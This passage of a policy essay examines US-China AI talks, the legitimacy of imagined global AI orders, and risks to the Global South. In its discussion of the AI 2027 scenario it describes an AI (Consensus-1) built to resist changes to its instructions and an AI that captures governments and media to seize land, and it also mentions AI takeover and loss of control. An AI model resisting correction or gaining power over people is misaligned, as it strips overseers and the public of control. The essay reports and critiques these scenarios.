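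Both announcements leave out several decisions that a channel like this needs. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were how the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line. An incident could be a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent or a market crash. Huxiu says the governments also differ over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants reciprocal rules, so that Washington can't set the threshold alone.

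Before warning the other about an AI incident, each government would have to learn of it. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A hotline can't make up for a delay like the roughly two months OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done in Australia.

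The government receiving a warning would also have to believe it. A country that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could call it an accident, so the channel would work better if the sender could offer evidence. That evidence might include records of what the AI did, which could reveal how an advanced system works or where a network is weak. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between proving a claim and protecting secrets in arms inspections. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

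### What Shenzhen added

The November meetings took place during another dispute over chips. On 16 November the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign datacentres. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the new limits broke understandings between the two leaders.

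Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The next day, Bessent gave the most far-reaching account of the result, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account is more general. In the Xinhua report quoted in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, Xi says the countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign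 ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Even Bessent's version leaves a lot undecided. A human would be involved whether a commander approved an entire operation and let AI choose every target or had to approve each strike separately. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

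Trump's remarks were vaguer. He said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. He also told Fox News that the two countries would work together on reasonable AI rules, although he has said elsewhere that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

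The two governments stayed in contact despite the dispute over chips. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of export curbs on several minerals used in chips and military equipment, and the two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. No outcome from that round had been widely reported by early December.

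### Speed, scope and triggers

The two governments can announce something quickly when their leaders want it. The White House announced an incident channel five days after Bessent's proposal. Turning an announcement into a working arrangement takes longer, and Bessent was still describing the channel as unfinished more than six weeks later. Even the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which only had to carry messages between two governments, did not begin operating until August 1963, about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

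Regular talks have been slower still. The AI talks in Manhattan came more than two years after the Geneva meeting, with a change of American president in between. China's Commerce Ministry called the Manhattan talks the "first dialogue" on AI within the trade negotiations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. In *AI 2040*, the two countries go from racing to pausing training, with mutual inspections, within a year. Nothing in the record up to December 2026 comes close to that pace, although neither government has yet been as frightened of AI as the leaders in that scenario.

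So far, the agreements have covered things that both sides can accept without giving up much, such as exchanging views, warning each other about accidents and keeping humans involved in military decisions. None limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, and none has a published system of inspections or penalties. Trump described the difficulty of going further when he spoke about nuclear arms after the Shenzhen meeting, saying it is very hard for a leader to admit to having 4,000 weapons and offer to give up half.

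Neither government has publicly proposed a stronger agreement, so one may still be possible. But experts on the relationship don't expect one soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

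Chan also suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable holding talks. This somewhat supports the idea that a lead can help diplomacy, but only for talks that don't require him to give up the lead.

It's harder to say what prompts an agreement. Accidents are a plausible cause, and they lead to the matching laws in CFG's scenario. But the leaders had summits scheduled in May, September and November 2026, and both wanted to preserve a truce in their trade war. Any of these could explain the timing of their announcement. Bessent and He Lifeng also lead the trade talks, so a collapse of the truce might end the AI dialogue too. But China kept talking after the United States accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September and restricted more chips in November.

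## Who consents to the new order

Only the United States and China took part in the talks in Geneva, Manhattan and Shenzhen, but nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries. Most imagined settlements also exclude these people, and some exclude American and Chinese citizens too. How serious this exclusion is depends on what gives an institution the right to make rules for people who never chose it.

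### A right to rule and a belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the moral sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right.

People can accept an institution that has no right to rule them. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people in both countries celebrate a treaty without knowing its real terms. Their belief in the treaty makes it easier to carry out, but it can't give the AI systems or the officials behind it a right to deceive them.

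Nobody can police every rule, so it still matters whether people believe the institution making the rules is legitimate. If they do, they have a reason to comply even with a rule they think mistaken. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company has to give up a valuable training method that its own regulators consider safe. If the company sees the ban only as the result of a quarrel between two presidents, it will probably look for a way around it.

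The right to rule might come from a fair procedure, such as an election or a freely negotiated treaty, or from good results, such as preventing a war. Most people care about both. They also tolerate a good deal of imperfection, since legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* attributes to the philosopher John Rawls the view that an institution can be unjust and still legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane support this view on practical grounds. They argue that refusing to support any institution until it is fully just would be self-defeating, because people disagree about what justice requires and making the world more just takes working institutions.

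### Niebuhr on why a constitution is not enough

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, wrote about plans for world government throughout the 1940s. Niebuhr (1942) described a dispute between idealists, who wanted a single global government, and realists, who doubted that one was possible. His best-known essay on the subject, *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), argued against the idea that a convention could end the danger of atomic war by writing a world constitution.

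Niebuhr argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that a government has only limited power to unite its people. People mostly obey laws because their community thinks the laws are roughly fair. The police can deal with a few offenders, but if half the population rejects the government, sending in the police starts a civil war. A community therefore has to exist before its constitution can work. The Americans who wrote theirs in 1787 had already fought a war together, and they spoke of making their union "more perfect". In a 1946 passage that Lovin quotes in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr wrote that all human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they began deliberately to change it.

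Niebuhr thought that the forces that might hold a world community together, which were trade, the fear of destruction and a sense of moral duty to all people, were too weak. He argued that peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy, but not out of fear of each other. This is a good objection to Wells's council of rulers, but a weaker one against *AI 2040*, where an AI that nobody controls could be the common enemy if both governments believed the threat was real.

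He also suspected the motives of some campaigners. According to Lovin, he told readers in 1946 that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian. Beijing could similarly object that much of the enthusiasm for Amodei's entente of democracies is anti-Chinese.

Niebuhr wanted people to keep trying to build a world community. Sabella explains in *The Peril and Promise of World Community* that Niebuhr considered the attempt almost inevitable, because the alternative was a cycle of catastrophic wars. But he objected to the shortcut of writing the constitution first.

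AI might make it possible to govern the world without first forming a world community. Niebuhr assumed that governments rule through human police and soldiers, who belong to the community and can refuse orders. Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the treaty in *AI 2027*, runs much of each country's infrastructure and would not refuse. Niebuhr made one exception to his rule that a government needs a community, for tyrannies that impose a government on people who share none. A world state held together by machines would fit that exception, so it could last without contradicting his argument.

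### Wendt on why a world state might come anyway

The political scientist Alexander Wendt reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that there will eventually be a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, but says his theory doesn't depend on the guess.

The theory relies on two processes. The first is a struggle for recognition, in which individuals and groups want others to treat them as subjects in their own right. The philosopher Hegel thought that this struggle gives individuals a shared identity and eventually a state, but stops there, leaving many separate states. Wendt thinks it has the same effect between states. The second process is that states with no authority above them keep developing more destructive weapons. This makes war harder to bear, while new technology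 makes it possible to organise a state on a larger scale.

The world passes through five stages, each a response to the instability of the one before. A bare system of states becomes a society of states, then a world society, then a system of collective security and finally a world state.

The theory offers a way for a world community to grow out of conflict, which Niebuhr found missing. It doesn't help an author whose scenario needs such a community by 2040. The theory also implies that an order is unstable if it denies recognition to some of its members, so a treaty that made most countries obey rules they had no say in would give them a lasting reason to resist.

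Wendt compares the formation of a world state to the growth of a puppy, which becomes a dog without aiming to, unless disease or death intervenes. The comparison allows for interruptions, and a nuclear war or an AI takeover might be a permanent one. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) replies that very little apart from death is beyond human free will. Shannon argues that by concentrating on an inevitable result, the theory distracts from the choices and conditions that could make a world state possible. Scenarios that don't explain how the rivalry is settled tend to omit these choices and conditions.

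Even if the theory were correct, it would not show that a world state had the right to rule. Wendt presents it as an explanation of where history is going and does not claim that the outcome is good. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) places him in a wider scholarly revival of the idea, in which some favour a formal world state and others a much looser system.

### A test for global institutions

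Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test that existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) could realistically pass. They rejected three simpler ones:

- The consent of states. Many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.
- The consent of democratic states. A weak democracy can't really refuse to join the WTO, because staying out would cost it too much. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners.
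- Global democracy. The world has no shared public debate and no political structure through which everyone could have an equal say. Niebuhr would have agreed.

Their own test combines several standards:

1. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should give their *ongoing consent*, perhaps by reaffirming the treaty at intervals. A few can refuse without making the institution illegitimate.
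2. *Minimal moral acceptability* means that the institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and enough to live on.
3. *Comparative benefit* means that it provides something that people couldn't get without it, and that no practical alternative would do much better.
4. *Integrity* means that it behaves roughly as it claims to. The United Nations (UN) programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food failed badly here, since more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
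5. *Accountability* requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone able to penalise it if it doesn't. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the standards themselves and the choice of who applies them.

An institution that meets more of the second, third and fourth standards has a stronger claim to legitimacy. It could miss one or two of them and still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough, provided it were able and willing to correct its faults.

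Buchanan and Keohane designed their test for institutions such as the WTO, which do not try to monopolise force. A world government with superintelligent police would be much more powerful and ought to meet a stricter test. Failing even Buchanan and Keohane's test is therefore a bad sign, and passing it would not be enough.

### Three imagined orders

The table applies these standards to Core Central, the AI that every government adopts in one of the Future of Life Institute's prizewinning worlds, and to the orders in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

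| Standard | Core Central | World government in *AI 2027* | Consortium in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent | Every government adopts it, but its creators don't explain how one could leave | Many countries join after coups or conflicts that end in America's favour | Most countries join within a year |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No obvious abuses | A bloodless coup in China; people's later rights are unclear | No obvious abuses of the most basic rights, but a serious threat to privacy |
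| Comparative benefit | Better government and living standards | Avoids war and human extinction | Avoids an uncontrolled race |
| Integrity | Promises fairness to every country, which is hard to check | UN branding and American control | Governments could ignore the privacy rule |
| Accountability | A watchdog made up partly of the AI it watches | A small committee that the public knows little about | Almost all research is public, but few countries can penalise anyone |

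Core Central has the best claim to consent, since each government adopts the AI for its own reasons. But governments that use it outperform their neighbours, so refusing puts a country at a greater disadvantage with each new member. The WTO has the same problem, but a country whose ministries all depend on one AI would find it even harder to leave. The world's planned vote on merging into a single state strengthens the claim to consent, though voters would need advice on the merger from someone other than Core Central.

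The world government in *AI 2027* has the weakest claim to consent. After a coup overthrows the Chinese government, elections could in principle produce a new one whose consent would count, but it could hardly refuse when Consensus-1 already runs much of the country. The old government's lack of consent proves little, because on Buchanan and Keohane's view a government that abuses its people has no legitimacy to give. American consent is also defective, because voters chose a president without knowing what the treaty was for.

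The strongest defence of the new order is that the alternative might be extinction. That could excuse serious faults if people could correct them later, but Consensus-1 is built to resist anyone who tries to change its instructions. The committee in charge might also keep power indefinitely.

*AI 2040* does best on openness. Companies publish almost all their research, so scientists anywhere can argue about whether a method is safe, and Buchanan and Keohane regard such outside critics as essential. But publication doesn't give those critics the power to penalise anyone. Buchanan and Keohane also describe the World Bank as highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors, and a Consortium that answered only to Washington and Beijing would have the same fault.

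This openness may also end when AI systems take over the most dangerous decisions. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects that by then every country with AIs will have given them its own values or left the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the AIs to then settle conflicts through economic bargaining he calls "incomprehensible". People cannot challenge terms they do not understand, and a country without its own AIs might have no representation in the bargaining.

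### Observers with hardly a vote

Alexander calls the other countries in the Consortium "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and receive datacentres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. He considers even this unnecessary because no other country could do much with AI, and on Astral Codex Ten he calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario".

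The scenario itself gives other countries slightly more say, since the Consortium's bans need a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power. The scenario doesn't define that power. If it matched the fixed shares of compute (35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else), the two powers could ban anything they agreed on, with 55% between them. If they disagreed, the other countries could decide. The United States would need support from countries holding about a third of the remaining 45%, and China about two-thirds.

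That would be real influence. If votes followed population instead, the United States would have about 4% of them, China 17% and all other countries 79%. But American and Chinese regulators and leaders decide the dispute of 2031. The critique *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any influence, because China wouldn't risk being outvoted by them.

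Some countries have more at stake than a vote on training methods. Mongolia would host America's new datacentres, and if the deal collapsed, it could expect Chinese troops on its soil because of a quarrel between the United States and China. Its government might accept that risk in return for the investment, but the risk is much greater than an observer normally takes.

Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would be unlikely to let the island vote on the arrangement. Astral Codex Ten says the important chip companies are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and lists the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as one of those companies. Both powers would audit the factories, so Chinese officials would inspect the industry that gives Taiwan much of its importance abroad.

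A commenter under *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that weak promises of this kind would not last, because for every plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that leaves more of it with the governments carrying it out, and those governments would prefer the second. One of the scenario's authors had already replied to the original post that the team had tried hard to keep power from concentrating. *Plan A* would give advanced AI to more companies in more countries and let the public see how developers train and regulate it. These measures would make a later seizure of power easier to notice, but they leave open who could stop it.

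### Consent at home

A president can agree to an international deal without having the authority to carry it out at home. *AI 2040* calls for foreign inspectors in private datacentres, a halt to training and the publication of valuable research. Each of these would probably be challenged in court in the United States.

The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The US law that implements the chemical weapons treaty also generally requires the government to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to let inspectors in.

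Congress could solve much of this by passing a law and paying the owners. A formal treaty would be harder, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate and therefore votes from both parties. Presidents can avoid the vote by making a less formal agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president can leave it just as easily. A president may also leave a treaty that the Senate has approved, as George W. Bush did when he withdrew from the treaty on missile defences without asking Congress.

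In China, the party's leaders could impose the deal on companies much more easily. But Chinese citizens have no competitive election in which to approve or reject it, so by Buchanan and Keohane's standard Beijing's signature adds little moral legitimacy, even though no peace is possible without that signature.

In the scenario Astral Codex Ten describes, AI forecasters whose predictions people have learned to trust convince doubtful American voters that the recommended policies will work. Each person would also receive a dividend of $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. Good forecasts could improve public debate, as long as voters could choose among advisers with no stake in the deal. The dividend would be popular, but the agreement would have to survive the 2032 presidential election before anyone had been paid.

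Support bought with money is also fragile. People who support a government for what they receive, as the hungry did in Wells's novel, may stop when the payments fall. Buchanan and Keohane think moral reasons can sustain support when interests change.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. People who face a shared danger still disagree over who sets the limits, who inspects sites linked to the military and who gets the gains. These questions would divide Congress as well as the two governments.

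### The case for acting without everyone's consent

Supporters of a deal between two powers can reply that an emergency leaves no time to ask everyone. They can add that if AI might escape control within a few years, the countries able to build it should stop building it first and admit others to the agreement later. Scher and colleagues' two-member council follows this reasoning, and Buchanan and Keohane's allowance for cases where the alternatives are grim supports it. But that allowance covers only institutions that can and will correct themselves, so an emergency agreement should have an expiry date and a timetable for admitting new members, both of which Wells's council lacked.

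Good results might also earn an institution some right to rule. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and didn't come from a free and fair agreement. This is plausible for a body that prevents a catastrophe. But people need reliable information to judge its results, and it is hard to show that a catastrophe would have happened without it.

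A sceptic of consent might reply that nobody consented to the present race either. A few companies are developing a technology that could endanger everyone, and people in Nigeria or Brazil have no vote on whether they continue. A treaty that bound those companies could reduce the power that people are subject to without their agreement. This is a strong argument against demanding perfect consent, but it doesn't justify every treaty, because a treaty should also be compared with a fairer one that the two powers could have offered.

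### An unequal treaty that most countries joined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest real case. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, and other countries that joined had to do without them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the draft together, although they were rivals at the time.

In return, the treaty recognises the other countries' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. These countries also joined because each wanted its neighbours to stay without the bomb. Almost every country eventually signed. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

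In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason, along with alliances and the cost of a weapons programme. But it shows that an unequal bargain can win wide acceptance if it protects the weaker members too.

The weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that the five nuclear powers it recognises promised to pursue disarmament, but none has disarmed. The total number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the other members could demand more in return for renewing it, but in 1995 they extended it indefinitely and gave up most of that leverage. Any of the five can also block an amendment. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning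 nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

An AI treaty that started with two privileged members could go the same way. The other members would also have to give up more, because most countries in 1968 had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, whereas nearly all of them will want AI for their economies. A fixed term, renewable only by a new vote, would protect them better than a promise to share power someday.

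### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The United Nations has tried to include everyone from the start. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue brings governments and other groups together each year, and its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

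Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which makes this procedure much more inclusive than a meeting between two presidents. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

Neither body can inspect a datacentre, limit a training run or punish a government. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI. They have broad consent partly because they require so little, so that consent is no evidence that the same countries would agree to binding limits.

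The panel could still give other governments some basis for judging whether a deal between the two powers was working, if American and Chinese inspectors gave it summaries of their findings. Buchanan and Keohane want independent outsiders to check what an institution reports and explain it to everyone affected. Washington would have to cooperate with a panel it voted against. Beijing would have to let outsiders judge evidence about its own laboratories, and its vote in the General Assembly did not commit it to that.

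## What happens to the Global South

Most of the countries that would join an AI treaty as junior members belong to the *Global South*, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, and much of Asia and the Pacific. (Writers disagree about whether it includes China.) In scenarios about AI, these countries tend to watch events, receive aid, provide land for other countries' machines, or become major powers because the rules of the exercise require it.

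### Watching and receiving

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China are preparing in February 2028 to mass-produce robots, while people in Africa, South America and the Middle East watch uneasily and see "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". *AI 2027* gives the three regions one sixteen-word sentence, then returns to American politics. A few months earlier, India joins a European call for a pause.

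In the slowdown ending, foreign aid and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) end poverty by 2029, "even in developing countries". The scenario gives this one sentence, although it would be among the greatest events in history. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect almost all government revenue to come from AI companies within a few years. The leading companies are American and Chinese, so a government in Malawi or Bolivia would have little to tax, and its people would depend on the aid.

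Rich countries could afford to give a dollar a day to each of the roughly 800 million people living in extreme poverty. This would cost about $290 billion a year. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, estimates this year's spending on compute by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion. Rich countries already have the money but don't make such a payment, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, so an author who expects donors to become more generous as they get richer has to explain why.

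*AI 2027* itself gives some reasons for doubt. The committee that controls the American superintelligence wonders whether its AI should serve all humans or just Americans, but mostly avoids the question. The AI later says it will help its masters fill the universe with colony worlds for "Americans and their allies".

### Hosting and rising

In the race ending, the special economic zones where AI runs the factories fill up by late 2029, and new ones open around the world. The new zones are "not a hard sell" because early investors have become trillionaires. A few months later, the AI easily gets permission to use land where people live, because it has captured governments and the media.

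*AI 2040* offers poorer countries more. Its fixed shares leave 45% of the world's compute and robots for everyone outside the United States and China. The average American would still have about fifteen times as much as the average person in this group of countries, which includes rich ones such as Japan and Germany. But the 45% share would be a big improvement on the present. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

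In the scenario, America builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, the most prominent host. Mongolia, a country of about 3.5 million people, borders only Russia and China, so America's chips and engineers would have to cross one of those countries by land or air. Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". A real Mongolian government would probably want some of the chips for its own use, a promise of defence, and compensation if either power destroyed the site.

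By contrast, one of the seven ground rules of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest was that India, Africa and South America would be fast-rising major players by 2045. The rule gave no cause for their rise. It stopped entrants from treating most of humanity as background, but it is as much an assumption as the peace between the great powers. It is also surprising, because many poorer countries have grown by selling the products of cheap labour, and AGI could make that labour much less valuable.

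### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) examine this danger in detail in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected the leading models to outperform people at many such tasks within five to ten years.

In these imagined futures, the economic damage to the Global South comes in stages. Companies in rich countries now pay people in poorer ones to answer calls, sell by telephone and maintain software. AI can automate this work first, so the companies bring it home. If robots then replace manual workers, factories may return to rich countries as well. Poorer countries lose export income and become more dependent on governments that already have more bargaining power.

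The second stage could take much longer than the first. A robot that costs $10 an hour to run would replace an American factory worker earning $30 but not a Bangladeshi one earning less than $1. Low wages could protect manual workers for some time, but only until robots became very cheap, as they do in *AI 2040*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to the scenario, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

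Abungu and colleagues add five other risks:

- War. Foreign powers already stand accused of arming the sides in Sudan with drones, and they could supply more capable AI weapons in the same way.
- Dictatorship. AI makes surveillance cheap, and it may be less likely than human soldiers to refuse an order to attack protesters. Courts and privacy laws in many of these countries are weak.
- Manipulation. Surveys find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do.
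- Culture. Developers train models mostly on Western text and Western judgments, so the models could spread Western values.
- Loss of control. An AI with the wrong goals could kill huge numbers of people, or everyone.

The arguments about trade and war are the strongest, because they extrapolate from what companies and governments already do. The argument about manipulation relies partly on studies of who believes misinformation, which may not show who would be fooled by a persuasive machine. Loss of control threatens everybody, but Abungu and colleagues consider it especially unjust for people to die from a technology that mainly benefits others. They apply all six risks to more than 130 countries (excluding China), but countries as different as Chile, India and Chad don't face the same dangers to the same degree.

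They doubt that governments in the Global South could protect their people through domestic law, because users can get round a national block and the datacentres that run the models are often abroad. They therefore want these governments to set up expert groups on highly capable AI, give it special attention in national policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western countries. They don't explain what such a coalition could offer or threaten.

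### The invisibility hypothesis

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that people could lose their place in the economy before any machine does their work. For example, a woman who sells vegetables for cash in a market in La Paz might earn a living and always repay her suppliers, but have no invoices, tax returns or bank statements. If an AI system decides who gets loans, it may have no data with which to assess her. Without a loan she can't build up a record of repayments, so the next system has no more data than the first.

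Lechuga López and Lara call someone *economically invisible* when the systems that govern credit, insurance, purchasing and public policy can't reliably observe or check that person's identity, transactions, output or risk. People with stable identities and standardised records are *machine-legible*. They hypothesise that as AI takes over allocating money and opportunities, it will favour machine-legible people and exclude much of the Global South, particularly informal workers and small producers.

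This reverses the usual worry about jobs. The market trader without complete digital records keeps her work but loses access to everything around it. AI may first replace office workers who have such records, because their work is already in a form it can handle.

They describe three possible futures:

- In the best, expert knowledge becomes so cheap that a child in a remote village gets the same medical and educational help as one in a rich city.
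- In the worst, the economy no longer needs most people. Colonial powers exploited people because they needed their labour, but an automated economy could simply bypass them and take minerals from their land with hardly any local workers.
- In the middle case, which they consider most likely, AI makes people who are already well-off richer, and everyone else gradually loses relevance without any obvious break.

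Some writers expect the divide between people inside the AI economy and people left out of it to run through countries as well as between them. A wealthy family in Nairobi or São Paulo, with capital and foreign connections, would probably stay part of the AI economy. A scenario that describes only what happens to "Africa" as a whole would miss this.

The idea is plausible, but it comes from a short workshop paper with no new data. Its evidence is citations and maps of income, corruption and population. These show that poverty and weak institutions are widespread, but not that AI excludes anyone. Human lenders also turn away people without records, so the question is whether AI makes this worse.

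Some evidence suggests that AI could help informal traders get loans. In 2020 Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile-phone records to choose poor people for emergency payments. This let it reach people about whom it had little other information, although anyone without a phone remained hard to find. Researchers could test whether AI helps informal traders by comparing how many get loans before and after lenders adopt it.

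The hypothesis also shows a gap in *AI 2027*'s account of how poverty ends, because a basic income reaches only people who can be identified and paid.

### What poorer countries could still withhold

A country whose workers have lost their economic value has to bargain with something else that others want.

Minerals are one possible source of leverage for the Global South. According to DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026), the United States partly rolled back its export controls in response to China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. But China refines most of the world's rare earths as well as mining them. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price rose sharply, but Chinese companies do most of the refining, and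 battery makers have been moving to designs without cobalt. An economy full of robots would still need metals, so this leverage could survive automation, unless AI also speeds up the search for substitutes.

Energy and land could become more valuable too. DGA Group reports that power shortages and slow permits have pushed American policymakers to look for sites abroad. The Gulf states have gained most from this so far, by offering energy and capital. Justin Alexander (2026) argues in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that they are still well placed. Joseph Jarnecki, quoted in RUSI's *Iran and the Middle East*, likewise thinks the incentives to build datacentres there remain "for now".

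The Gulf states, however, are rich enough to pay for part of the construction themselves. A poorer country with sunshine and empty land competes with dozens of others, so a company can play them off against each other. The host gains bargaining power once the company has spent billions on a building it can't move, but that may not help Mongolia, whose datacentres would be put there so that an army could reach them.

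Data and markets depend more on people. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the order only after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. This shows that a large country can enforce conditions at home, a power that Abungu and colleagues tend to underestimate. India has even more users. ORF Middle East, a research group, estimates that about 100 million people there use OpenAI's services, making India the company's second-largest market. But it warns that having many users does not amount to market power, since companies earn more from each customer in North America and Europe. If AI takes people's jobs, they will have even less to spend. Developers may also need less of their data as models learn from material that other models produce.

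A government can also refuse to sign. A treaty limiting AI has to cover almost the whole world, because a company or a rival power could otherwise put a secret project in a country that hasn't joined. Even the signature of a country with no AI industry is therefore valuable, and automation wouldn't change that. In criticism quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier, a former British government official, singles out the claim in *AI 2040* that it would be "surprisingly easy" to win over the rest of the world. Friedman expects governments to demand access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. But the two great powers might find it easier to threaten a small country than to meet its demands, so refusing would be much safer as part of a large group. Votes at the United Nations also give countries leverage only as long as the two powers want its approval.

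The leverage that best survives the loss of jobs comes from minerals, energy, land and the power to refuse. In practice, whoever governs controls all of these. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI companies to an impoverished country with giant oil fields. A ruler who lives off foreign datacentres would be in a similar position, needing neither the people's work nor their taxes, and could sign a deal that did little for them.

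Most of this leverage is also greater while the United States and China compete. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it. If the two AI powers ran a joint regime, a country that disliked their terms could not turn to a rival power for better ones. A settlement could make poorer countries safer but weaken their bargaining position.

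### What governments have asked for

In practice, governments in the Global South have mostly sought a share of AI and shown less interest in limiting it. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali backed a declaration proposing a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, to pay for things like compute and training.

India pursued similar aims when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. India organised it around people, the planet and progress, and assigned one of the seven working groups to widen access to AI resources. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. The declaration is voluntary and does not limit how powerful AI systems may be. The American delegation told the summit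 that it rejected global governance of AI.

These priorities differ from those of Abungu and colleagues, who want governments to concentrate on highly capable AI and its dangers. But they are easy to understand, since a health minister whose clinics lack doctors has an immediate use for today's AI and little influence over what American laboratories build next. The two aims could also conflict, because a treaty that made chips scarce would probably leave the poorest buyers with the fewest.

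The governments disagree about how much to restrain the technology. Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and the Philippines want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. India considers this premature, and in 2023 voted against a UN resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views on such weapons.

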